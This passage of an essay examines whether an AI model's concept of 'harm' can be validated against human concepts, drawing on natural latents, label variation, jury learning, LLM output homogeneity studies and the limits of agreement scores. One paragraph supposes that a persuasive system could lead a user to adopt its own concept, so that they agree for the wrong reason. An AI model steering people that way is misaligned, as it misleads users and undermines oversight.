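Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and one agent's variable Λ is redundant while the other's, Λ′, mediates. The theorem is that Λ must then be a function of Λ′. This is because Λ can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and Λ′ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including the value of Λ. If both variables meet both conditions, each is a function of the other, so the two agents have the same variable under different names.

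If the human variable for harm were natural, the theorem would guarantee that the inspector could in principle compute it from the model's hidden variables, however strange these were. But she might need all the variables that the model uses to connect the two parts of the world, so the theorem doesn't imply that any single direction corresponds to harm. It also doesn't identify the function that translates between the model's variables and the human one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

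In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. If Λ′ fails to mediate by at most ε_med, and each part of the world leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ, then the uncertainty that remains about Λ once Λ′ is known is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

Their worked example is a coin that may be biased to any degree, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates exactly. The majority in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. The two majorities tend to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of 0.5. On average, the second batch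 leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

The theorem then guarantees that another agent, who thinks in terms of the coin's bias, can work out Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is conservative but still useful. In this example, two agents with different concepts can translate from one to the other almost perfectly.

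Two people's verdicts about harm, by contrast, may have no exact natural latent. Let X₁ be Ana's verdict on an act and X₂ be Ben's, and suppose that each says "yes" half the time and they agree on 80% of acts. A redundant variable must have the same value whether it is read from Ana's verdict or Ben's. But Ana's "yes" sometimes goes with Ben's "yes" and sometimes with his "no", so the variable must have the same value for all verdicts. It therefore can't explain why Ana and Ben usually agree, which a natural latent would have to do.

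An approximate latent doesn't help much either. If we take Ana's verdict as the latent, Ben's verdict leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem's bound is twice this, about 1.44 bits, which is more than the one bit of uncertainty there was to begin with, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If Ana and Ben agreed on 99% of acts, the bound would be about 0.16 bits.

A defender of the shared concept could say that single verdicts are the wrong things to observe, because each reveals little, just as one flip reveals little about a coin's bias. Wentworth and Lorell note that grouping many observations into large batches usually makes the bounds much better. Harm might likewise be inferred from many of an act's effects taken together, such as injuries, fear and lost work. This is plausible for poisoning a well, where observing half of the victims would be enough to show what had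 happened to the rest. It is less plausible for harm in general, because a broken arm and a humiliating story have few effects in common.

Wentworth and Lorell cite how quickly babies learn words, and the fact that people can communicate at all, as evidence that concepts converge in practice. They also point out that researchers find concepts people recognise inside neural networks and can successfully merge parts of different networks.

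Each of these observations has other explanations. Babies may guess the same meanings because they have similar brains, which a machine lacks. The networks are better evidence, but many of them learned from text and pictures that people produced, so they may have picked up human concepts from us rather than from the world. Communication also works well enough when people agree only about clear cases, so its success is good evidence that their concepts roughly converge but poor evidence about borderline cases. Marti and colleagues' participants had many variants of each concept, yet mostly assumed that others agreed with them.

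### Whether concepts can be similar without sharing anything

Someone who gives up on a single shared concept might say that a machine's concept only has to be similar to ours. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the 1990s that concepts can be similar only if some concepts are identical. They were objecting to Paul Churchland, who thought of a concept as a position in a space of possible brain states. *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica* discusses their dispute in detail.

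On Churchland's account, two people's concepts are similar if they are at nearby positions, which requires them to be in the same space. Suppose that Ana places acts according to how cruel and how injurious they are, while Ben places them according to how injurious they are and whether the victim consented. The distance between Ana's "theft" and Ben's "theft" is then undefined. To put both in one space, we would have to say that some of their axes are the same, which seems to mean that Ana and Ben share the concepts those axes represent. Similarity was supposed to replace identity between concepts, but it would then depend on some concepts being identical.

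Churchland later replied by comparing distances within each space. For example, the distances between three acts might be as follows, with each person's space measured in its own units.

| Pair of acts | Distance for Ana | Distance for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and fraud | 2 | 1 |
| Theft and assault | 6 | 3 |
| Fraud and assault | 7 | 3.5 |

Ana's distances are all twice Ben's, so the three acts form a triangle of the same shape in both spaces, whatever the axes are. Churchland drew on experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained small neural networks to classify colours. The networks received the colours in different codes and had different numbers of internal units, but the distances between internal states for different colours in one network were closely correlated with those in another.

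This answers the objection about axes well, but we still need something shared to tell us which of Ben's points to compare with Ana's "theft". Laakso and Cottrell could match the points because they had shown every network the same colours. For Ana and Ben, we could use the acts they both judge. It is much easier to establish that two people are judging the same acts than that they share a concept.

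The inspector could use this method too, by comparing the distances between acts in the model with how different those acts seem to people. Even a perfect match wouldn't be enough, since Ana and Ben could have the same triangle and still draw the line between harmful and harmless acts in different places. Distances also don't show what a system does with a concept. A machine that seeks out harm could have the same distances between acts as one that avoids it.

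### When there is no expert to ask

The shared-concept view explains disagreement about bookends less easily, because nobody defers to a specialist about what counts as furniture. A cabinetmaker knows more than most people about joints and varnish, but not about whether bookends are furniture. Putnam himself gave "chair" as an example of a word with no division of linguistic labour. He also accepted that many words have borderline cases, that the line between these and the clear cases is itself fuzzy, and that speaking of *the* set of things a word applies to is a severe idealisation.

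Natural facts don't always settle the question either. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions, and some diseases are only clusters of symptoms with no common cause. Putnam held that when the samples have no common hidden structure, or too many different ones, superficial features determine what the word applies to. But people often weigh those features differently. Even when there is a common structure, which parts of it matter depends on people's interests. A swimmer would call the contents of Lake Michigan water, but a chemist who needs a pure sample might not.

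Experts can also disagree for reasons other than ignorance. Botanists count tomatoes as fruit, but in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court ruled that they were vegetables for import duties. In 2006, astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. A machine that had learned the word from older textbooks would then have misclassified Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed. In such cases, deferring to experts means accepting a decision, and the machine's developer first has to choose whose decision to accept.

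"Harm" is a mixture of these cases. Ana would defer to a doctor about whether a vaccination can injure a child, and perhaps to a lawyer about what counts as harm in court. She probably doesn't think any profession knows better than she does whether a true but humiliating story harms the person it is about.

Defenders of the view can't easily settle the matter by appealing to the community's usage, because the community is divided and siding with the majority would bring back a version of the human baseline. Some philosophers hold that people can think with a concept that nobody fully grasps yet, so Ana and Ben could share a concept of harm even though neither has got it right. This position is coherent, and perhaps attractive for moral concepts, where people may share a concept and have rival conceptions of it, but it gives the inspector no one to consult. Alternatively, there may be no correct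 answer about the story, in which case the machine can't be wrong about it and the developer needs some other reason to prefer one answer.

The view still helps to sort disagreements. The inspector could ask each of her hundred people what would change their mind about the plan to release a chemical into the river. If most of them are guessing about how toxic the chemical is, she should compare the model with a toxicologist and disregard the vote. But if the forty have read the toxicologist's report, accept all of it and still call the plan harmless, neither Putnam's argument nor Burge's gives her a reason to overrule them.

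## The view that no single human concept is the standard, and the choice of whom to compare with

Suppose the toxicologist reports that the chemical will make nobody ill but will kill most of the river's fish for one summer. The inspector's hundred people all accept the report, but sixty count the lost fishing as harm to someone and forty call it an inconvenience. People who hold the fourth view would advise the inspector to treat the sixty-forty split itself as the human answer and compare her model with it, rather than look for a single correct answer.

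They also think she would lose useful information by recording only the majority's "yes". Nearly everyone agrees that poisoning a well harms people. If she records just "yes" for both the well and the river, a system trained on her records can't learn that people are divided about the river but not the well.

### Comparing probabilities with shares of people

Developers usually pay several people to label each item, keep only the most common answer (the "gold label") and treat it as the truth that a system has to learn. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues against this practice. A gold label makes sense for whether a picture contains a bird, but much less for whether a comment is toxic, because competent people answer that question differently even when they are paying attention. She calls such differences "human label variation". She avoids "disagreement" because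 it implies that the answers can't all be valid, and she reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention.

The idea is older than the term. According to Plank, language researchers were writing about annotators' disagreements by 2005, mostly as a problem to resolve. In 2011, Alm suggested that for subjective questions it may be more useful to ask whether an answer is acceptable than whether it is right. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reported plausible variation in at least 20% of their data on people's judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. By then some researchers were training systems on the share of people who gave each answer, not just on the most common answer.

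The inspector can test her model in the same spirit. For each case, she takes the share of people who gave each answer and the probability that the model gives it, and works out how far apart the two sets of numbers are. One measure that researchers use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(a) × log₂(p(a) / q(a)),

where p(a) is the share of people who give answer a and q(a) is the model's probability for it. D is 0 when the two match exactly. For the plan to release the chemical, three invented models might compare with the sixty and the forty like this:

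| Model | Probability of "yes, it harms someone" | Gives the majority's answer? | D, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | yes | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | yes | 0.80 |
| C | 0.45 | no | 0.07 |

A test against the gold label would pass B and fail C. But C is a much better match for the split in people's answers. It is only 15 points away, while B gives an almost one-sided answer to a question that divides them.

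D is infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person gave. This is a reason to prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that is always finite. The hundred people are only a sample. If the true share of people who would give an answer is 60%, the share among a hundred people will typically be off by about 5 points, and among five people by about 22. Datasets with a handful of labels per item therefore give little information about the spread on any single item, though they can still be useful over thousands of items.

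### Populations with the same spread

A split of sixty to forty could come from sixty people who always say "yes" and forty who always say "no", or from a hundred unsure people who each say "yes" 60% of the time. Two random people agree about 52% of the time in either population, but people who are asked again would repeat their own answer 100% of the time in the first and 52% in the second. A model that says "yes" with a probability of 0.6 matches the overall split in both, but it behaves like one unsure person from the second population, not like the people with firm opinions in the first.

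The share of people who accept each case also does not show which answers go together. One group of the Leuven students mostly accepted darts as a sport but not hiking, and the other did the reverse. A model could match the overall share for each activity without representing either group's idea of a sport.

### How well language models reproduce human variety

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used a measure that separates wavering within one person from lasting differences between people. In an earlier experiment, people had seen a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and picked the colour they most associated with it from 88 options, then did so again in a second block. One person's two choices were closer together, on average, than the choices of two different people. The measure is roughly the difference between these two distances, averaged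 over people and words. It was 15.82 for people, and would have been near 0 if they had all shared the same loose association.

Murthy and colleagues then tested language models on 199 such words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. To vary the simulated people, they raised the model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, or began the prompt with a description of a person, a text on an unrelated topic, or scrambled nonsense. They used ten open models of about 7 billion parameters each, in five pairs. One model in each pair had undergone alignment training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people, or another AI system, prefer.

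None of the models reached the human score on colours. The second task used Marti and colleagues' similarity questions. For people, the estimated probability that a word had more than one concept averaged 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most models scored well below this, but a few without alignment training reached the human level. The claim in the abstract that no model did is therefore slightly too strong.

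The human figures are a bit puzzling. Marti and colleagues found at least five groups for every animal, which would make more than one concept almost certain. Both figures would make sense if they measured the chance that two random people belong to different groups. The comparison between people and models is valid either way, as long as Murthy and colleagues calculated the figure the same way for both.

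Alignment training generally reduced the variety further. On the similarity questions it lowered the estimated probability by about 8 percentage points, though the pair based on Google's Gemma was an exception. Irrelevant or scrambled text increased variety more than descriptions of people did, which suggests that the extra variety was mostly noise rather than imitation of the people described. Unlike people, the models also did not vary more about politicians than about animals. These were small models tested on simple English tasks, and larger ones might behave differently.

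The evidence so far doesn't suggest that larger models come closer to the variety of human answers. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) asked three models for the first words that came to mind for each of 490 cue words, repeating each cue 100 times per model. They compared the answers with those of about 100 people per cue. People gave 38.4 different first answers per cue on average. Mistral-7B gave 14.5, Llama-3.1-8B gave 6.8, and Qwen-2.5-32B, the largest, gave 1.4. Rodriguez and colleagues describe Qwen as behaving like one "prototypical" person who always gives the most common answers. Because the comparison covers only three models, from different developers, it can't show that size caused the difference.

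Given the cue "beach", 47% of people answered "sand". Mistral gave that answer 49% of the time, Llama 31% and Qwen 100%. An agreement score would favour Qwen, because it matches a random person 47% of the time, while two random people match only about a quarter of the time, since people gave 30 different answers. Comparing how often each answer occurs would favour Mistral, at least on "sand". Raising the temperature to make a model's answers more varied doesn't fix the mismatch with people's answers. At the highest setting, Mistral gave nearly as many different answers per cue as people did, but the answers were much less typical of people.

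Asking several models instead of one doesn't recover much of the human variety either. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 105 models from more than twenty developers gave one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers about trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers. In the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. When Parikh gave each model a single vote in 14 of these categories, the effective number of different answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

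The comparison is loose because the human data came from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many examples as they could. Parikh expects a more varied group of people would give more varied answers. Naming a tree is also a different task from judging whether something is one. Models almost never named "orange" as a fruit, while 14% of people named it first, but presumably the models and the people would all classify an orange as a fruit.

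Parikh also examined when the variety disappears during training, using models whose developers published intermediate versions. The largest drop came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% at that stage, and later training on preferences changed it little. Some of this rise may just reflect the model learning to answer questions at all. The result is still compatible with the effect Murthy and colleagues found. Most of their models without alignment training had already been fine-tuned on instructions, so any variety lost at that earlier stage would not have shown up in their comparison.

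All three studies measured how varied a model's own answers are. A model that always says "sand" might still be able to estimate that about half of people would say it. For a system that makes plans, the ability to estimate this matters more than varied answers. People might well want the system to recognise, before it releases the chemical, that people would be divided. They would not want it to release the chemical on four days out of ten because 40% of people approve. The lack of variety is a more direct problem for developers who use models in place of human labellers, since they would see far less disagreement than exists.

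### Whose answers to use

Even a model that reproduced the sixty-forty split perfectly would match only the people the inspector happened to ask about the plan, and other people might split differently.

| Who answers | How many say the plan would harm someone |
|---|---|
| 100 members of the public | 60 |
| 10 toxicologists | 2 |
| 20 people who fish downstream | 18 |
| The user, who owns the factory | no |
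| The inspector | yes |

She could construct an average person from the public's answers. Averaging counts everyone equally and lets careless mistakes cancel out, and it works well if people rate harm on a scale and differ only a little. But if half of them rate a plan's harm at 10 out of 100 and half at 90, the average person's rating is 50, which nobody agrees with.

The majority at least consists of real people, and voting is a familiar way to settle a dispute that has no correct answer. However, the same people can lose every vote. If forty per cent of people have a narrower conception of harm than the rest, they may get their way in none of the cases that divide people, rather than in forty per cent of them.

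The facts aren't in dispute here, so the usual reason for choosing experts doesn't apply. The toxicologists mostly answer "no" because they take "harm" to mean injury to health. That usage is reasonable in their profession, but their training doesn't make it the right one for this decision. Experts can also disagree with each other. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web links they assessed.

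When someone asks a system for help, the user's own concept is often the best standard, because the aim is to do what that person meant. If a user asks for a harmless practical joke, it's reasonable to go by what he and his friends consider harmless. But the factory owner is asking for permission to do something to other people, and letting him define "harm" would give them no protection. The inspector would also have to check a different concept for every customer.

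The people who fish downstream will live with the consequences, and they probably know things about the river that the others don't. This gives them a strong claim to be heard. But they also have a reason to exaggerate the harm, just as the factory owner has a reason to understate it. A deeper difficulty is that someone has to decide who is affected before asking them. A person who thinks only illness counts as harm might say the plan affects nobody. Some of those affected, such as young children and people not yet born, can't answer at all.

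The overseer's claim is different because the inspector will use the label "harm" to predict which plans the model will avoid. Suppose she, like Ana, thinks spreading a true but humiliating story harms its victim, but her colleagues checked the label against people who, like Ben, think it doesn't. She will expect the model to avoid spreading such stories, and it won't. The label will help her predict what the model does only if it fits her own concept, even if hers is unusual, or if she knows how the two differ.

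This doesn't entitle her to decide for the people downstream. Understanding a system and setting limits for it are separate jobs that may need different standards. She could compare the model's concept with her own to predict its plans, and then ask the people affected whether those plans are acceptable. Arguments about whose concept to use are needlessly hard when people assume that one group's concept has to serve for both jobs.

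### Evidence that the choice changes the verdict

Researchers often describe language models as human-like without specifying which humans they mean. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. For 49 of the nations, they also had a measure of cultural distance from the United States. The greater this distance, the less GPT's answers resembled the national averages (r = −.70). Its answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and answers from Ethiopia and Pakistan were among the least similar.

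Most of that survey is about attitudes, but Atari and colleagues also used a task that is closer to sorting concepts. People see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that go together. Some pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, and others pair hair with shampoo because people use shampoo on hair. Neither answer is a mistake. People in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies tend to pair by category, and people elsewhere pair by relationship more often. GPT's answers were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. GPT would presumably do well on this task if a developer used Dutch answers as the human baseline, and worse if the baseline came from a country where most people pair by relationship.

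GPT's description of the average person was also WEIRD. When Atari and colleagues asked it how an average person might complete sentences beginning "I am", it mostly listed personal characteristics, such as being athletic or hard-working. People in many societies mention family and social roles more. A developer who can't afford a worldwide survey therefore shouldn't just ask a model what the average person thinks.

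These results are from 2023 and from one developer's models, so they don't show how far current systems lean the same way. National averages also hide disagreement within nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States, but in some respects they were unlike any nation's, so they aren't necessarily a good match for Americans' answers. For a model of any age, whether its answers look human or odd can depend on which people they are compared with.

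Gordon and colleagues show that the choice of whom to compare with can matter within a single dataset. They trained a system to predict how each individual annotator would rate the toxicity of a comment. A developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women drawn evenly from four ethnic groups. The system picks annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this many times with different annotators, so the developer can see how often another jury with the same make-up would reach a different verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

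Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for this task. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries the dataset would have produced by default. The verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 14% of comments. Some of this difference may not be due to the choice of people, because the classifier was also worse than Gordon and colleagues' system at predicting individual ratings (an average error of 1.05 points, against 0.62).

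Even so, 14% is a lot for a company that moderates millions of comments. This result is compatible with the *PluriHarms* experiment, even though raters' traits explained very little of the variation in their ratings there. If many comments are close to the line between toxic and acceptable, a small shift in the average rating can move a fair number of them across it. Juries are also made up of individuals, who can differ a great deal within any demographic group.

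Using a jury makes the developer's choice visible, but she still has to choose who is on it. Gordon and colleagues say that their method helps when the person using it has good intentions. Someone with worse intentions could keep changing the jury until it gave the verdict he wanted, then claim that a diverse panel had approved it. It would be safer to settle on the jury before looking at the verdicts.

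### Acting on a divided answer

The main objection to keeping the spread of human judgments is that it doesn't produce a decision. The model has to either release the chemical or not, and a sixty-to-forty split doesn't settle which it should do. Gordon and colleagues similarly object to systems that only predict how many people would disagree, because someone who has to act also needs to know who disagrees and why.

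Critics also say that keeping the full spread of answers preserves people's mistakes. Some of the forty may have misread the toxicologist's report. Asking everyone again a week later would expose careless slips, but someone who firmly misunderstood it will give the same wrong answer twice. Plank wants to keep variation and discard errors, but acknowledges that telling them apart is an unsolved problem.

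Prejudice is a worse problem, because a prejudiced answer may be neither careless nor based on a misreading. Suppose a quarter of a village says that driving out a minority family wouldn't harm anyone. A model that matched the village perfectly would give this answer a probability of 0.25, and if its developers lowered that to 0.01, its score for matching the village would get worse. Atari and colleagues note that training a model not to produce harmful content may make it less like people, since people do say hateful things. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia separately tested how close five models' answers were to those of WEIRD countries and whether the answers conflicted with human rights principles. Measuring these separately seems right, because the number of people who hold a view doesn't settle whether a system should act on it.

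Those who defend using the spread of human answers as a standard can reply that recording an opinion isn't endorsing it. The village's answers are a measurement, and deciding what to do about them is a separate step. I think this is correct, but it means that the spread can show only whether a model understands what people think, and a developer needs something else to decide how the model should behave.

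One simple addition is a vote. It doesn't have to be a majority vote, and this is where the full spread is more useful than a gold label. Suppose that carrying out a harmful plan would be k times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If the developer treats the share of people who say "harm" as the probability that the plan is harmful, the system should block any plan for which this share exceeds

1 / (1 + k).

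The rule is an ordinary majority vote when k = 1, while k = 9 lets a tenth of the people block a plan. If the developer has kept everyone's answers and not only the winning ones, she can change the threshold for a more dangerous system without asking people again.

The weak step is treating a share of people as a probability. Everyone already agrees about what will happen, so the forty who call the lost fishing an inconvenience aren't evidence of a 40% chance of no harm. In such a case, the threshold sets how many objectors it takes to stop a plan. That may still be a sensible rule, but a low threshold lets small groups, including prejudiced ones who claim that a minority's presence harms them, block many plans.

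When people are divided, a system could also abstain and leave the decision to a person. Gordon and colleagues mention a study in which people who saw arguments for competing answers, apparently from an AI system, reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves. This seems a sensible use of a reviewer's time, and in the river example abstaining would at least stop the model from acting on its own. But if the plan were to open a dam before a flood, waiting for a reviewer might do more damage than a wrong answer. The system also has to recognise which cases divide people, and the person who decides has only her own concept of harm to go by unless she sees how others answered.

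The remaining reply is to settle the meaning in conversation with the user. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a woman who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but she had imagined bold shapes and less text. Both readings are reasonable. If she just asks for something less childish, the system may change the wrong thing.

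Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system should show her how it is interpreting the phrase by listing the features it considers relevant, what each should be like, and which matter most. If it lists colour, lettering and pictures, she might add the amount of text. She could also ask it to imagine a child looking at the poster from across a hallway, which would make large lettering more important without her having to specify a size. She and the system can stop once the remaining differences no longer matter for the task, even if their ideas of the poster are not identical.

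This avoids the problem of choosing a population, since only the concepts of the two parties doing the work have to fit. It also suits the way people often use words. What counts as "appealing" depends on the poster and the child, so a survey of a thousand strangers would be of little help. It is still a proposal, though. Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate it by reinterpreting problems users had with three existing systems, but they don't test whether it would have solved them.

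The method would also help the inspector less than it helps the person with the poster. Subramonyam and colleagues state that the interpretation on the screen need not accurately describe what happens inside the model. The user can spot a misunderstanding as soon as they look at a poster, but a misunderstanding about harm may stay hidden until the model carries out a plan. Either the user or the system can adjust to the other, so a persuasive system might lead the user to adopt its concept, and they would then agree for the wrong reason.

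Conversation works best when the people talking are the only ones affected by the result. The factory owner and his system might quickly agree that "harm" means illness, and by that definition the plan would be harmless. To protect the people who fish downstream, someone would have to bring them into the conversation or set limits that the owner can't negotiate away.

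## What an agreement score can and cannot show

Whichever people the inspector chooses, she will probably compare how often the model agrees with a person to how often two people agree with each other. Suppose these rates are 71% and 68%. A model that misjudges every case of one particular kind could get exactly the same scores, so they don't show that the model has those people's concept of harm, even allowing for the usual variation between people.

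### Random departures and fixed ones

Assume that every case has a common verdict, and that each person independently departs from it on 20% of cases. Two people give the same answer when both give the common verdict or both depart from it, so they agree on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of cases. A machine that always gives the common verdict agrees with each person 80% of the time. It beats the human baseline by 12 points just because it adds no departures of its own.

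Now suppose that the machine gives the wrong verdict on a fixed 15% of cases, namely all those in which the victim never finds out. On these, it agrees only with the 20% of people who happen to depart from the common verdict. Its agreement with each person is

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71%,

which is still above the baseline. This is a systematic error, meaning that it recurs on one kind of case and doesn't average out, and no person in the example has it. Someone who misjudges one secret harm will usually judge the next one correctly, while the machine misjudges them all. It would probably pass the Alternative Annotator Test as well, since that test also counts agreements.

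The blind spot could be even larger than 15%. If people err at random on a share e of cases, two of them agree on 1 − 2e(1 − e) of cases. A machine that is wrong on a fixed share s agrees with each person on (1 − e) − s(1 − 2e). These are equal when s = e, so a machine can match the baseline with a blind spot as large as one person's random error. Careless annotators therefore make a machine look better relative to the baseline. If people erred on 30% of cases, the baseline would fall to 58%, but the score of the machine with the 15% blind spot would fall only to 64%, doubling its lead to 6 points.

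An average can also hide a lasting split between people. If the same people always split 60 to 40 on contested cases, two random people agree on 52% of those cases. A machine that follows the majority agrees with a random person on 60% of them, but never with anyone in the minority. If only a fifth of all cases are contested and everyone agrees about the rest, two people agree about 90% of the time overall and the machine scores 92%. The machine then seems to match people in general very well, even though it sides against the minority whenever the two groups differ.

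### Ratings and the noise ceiling

A machine can also agree with people more than they agree with each other when they rate cases on a scale. If each person's ratings are the sum of a shared signal and independent personal noise, and two people's ratings correlate at r, then each person's ratings correlate with the shared signal at √r, which is higher. With the correlations of .3 to .6 between people in Barsalou's experiments, a machine that produced only the shared signal would correlate with each person at about .55 to .77.

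A machine could also add a fixed quirk to the signal. If each person's ratings have a variance of 1, and the quirk has a variance of q and is unrelated to the signal, then the machine's correlation with each person is r/√(r + q), which equals r when q = 1 − r. As with yes-or-no answers, the machine can have a systematic error as large as one person's noise and still match the baseline.

A better standard is how well a perfect model could do. Neuroscientists need this when they test models of the brain on noisy recordings, and they call it the noise ceiling. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a brain region by how different its responses are to each pair of stimuli. They then correlate a model's differences with those of each volunteer. The noise ceiling is the average correlation that the true model would reach. Nobody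 knows the true model, so Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling in two ways:

- For the upper estimate, they average all the volunteers' data and correlate the average with each volunteer. The average contains some of each volunteer's own noise, so it fits too well.
- For the lower estimate, they leave one volunteer out, average the others and correlate this average with the volunteer they left out. An average of a few people is still noisy, so it tends to fit worse than the true model would.

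The method also works for ratings of harm. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.5 and there are many cases, the estimates would be roughly as follows.

| Number of people | Lower estimate | True model | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With two people, the lower estimate is the correlation between them, which is the human baseline. A developer who uses the baseline as a target is therefore aiming for the lowest estimate of the ceiling. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the machine's 71% is nine percentage points below the 80% ceiling.

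Reaching the ceiling doesn't prove that a machine has no faults. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a model near the ceiling can't be statistically rejected, and that revealing any remaining shortcomings would take more data. Suppose a machine reproduces the shared signal but rates one case in a hundred two standard deviations too low, and those cases are all secret poisonings. The inspector would want to know about this fault, but with 12 people the machine would still score about 0.68, just inside the range in the table.

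All differences between people, even stable ones, also count as noise when the ceiling is calculated, so a machine can reach it just by averaging the judgments of two groups that disagree.

### Agreeing with people more than they agree with themselves

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to show that a system's performance can exceed the level of agreement between people. Machine-learning researchers have often treated that level as the most a system could achieve, and some still do. For example, *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the agreement between two human annotators as an upper bound for its automatic evaluator.

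In their first simulation, each case has a single feature x, and two annotators independently say "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training cases, and both label the same 100 test cases. A simple statistical model learns from the training labels. The F1 score combines the share of a judge's "yes" answers that are right with the share of "yes" cases the judge finds. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' average score against each other was 0.58. The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one.

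The two annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person answering the same questions twice. A person's retest consistency therefore isn't an upper limit either, and a model can agree with her more often than she agrees with her own earlier answers.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds, made their answers less random, and had them use a second feature that was hidden from the model. In some runs they also made the model's answers noisy. In 46 of the 54 combinations of settings, the model still outscored the annotators on average. Its lead grew as the annotators' thresholds moved apart, because it learned a threshold between theirs.

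Richie and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't stop improving a model once it agrees with people as much as they agree with each other. Someone inspecting the model should worry more that a high agreement score can hide a feature the model ignores. Suppose people judge harm mainly by injury and partly by whether the victim consented. If consent matters much less than injury, a model that ignores consent could agree with people more than they agree with each other.

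An agreement score can also make a machine look worse than it is. If a question has a right answer that people sometimes miss, a machine that answers correctly loses points whenever they miss it. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy measured against combined human labels can be treated as a lower bound on a model's true accuracy. That bound is unreliable when the machine shares people's mistakes, as it might with the tampered camera, because agreement then overstates accuracy.

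### Clear cases and contested ones

A single agreement score doesn't show which items annotators disagree on. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) points out that annotators can get the same score whether they agree or disagree on the most important items.

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this in datasets where five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared people's answers with those of language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On one part of a dataset called MNLI, Sonnet seemed to agree with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The scores below are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

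| Items | Share of items | People with each other | Sonnet with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Sonnet's overall score combines a shortfall on the clear items with a lead on the contested ones, where a lead is easy to get. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin flip always matches one of them, so it agrees with people half the time, while they never agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated labeller that answered at random. It seemed to do as well as people when most items were contested, but much worse as the share of clear items rose.

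The comparison on clear items is slightly biased against Sonnet, though. People score 1.00 there only because Elangovan and colleagues selected the items on which all five people agreed, and a sixth might have disagreed. In the example where everyone departs at random on 20% of cases, a sixth person would match a unanimous five 80% of the time.

Sonnet gave the unanimous answer on 89% of the clear MNLI items. Individual people gave the majority's answer on about 88% of all the items, including the contested ones. A sixth person would probably have scored higher than 88% on the clear items alone, but perhaps not much higher than Sonnet. The evidence that Sonnet does worse than a person would is stronger for the SNLI dataset. Individuals again matched the majority on about 88% of all items, while Sonnet gave the unanimous answer on only 80% of the clear ones.

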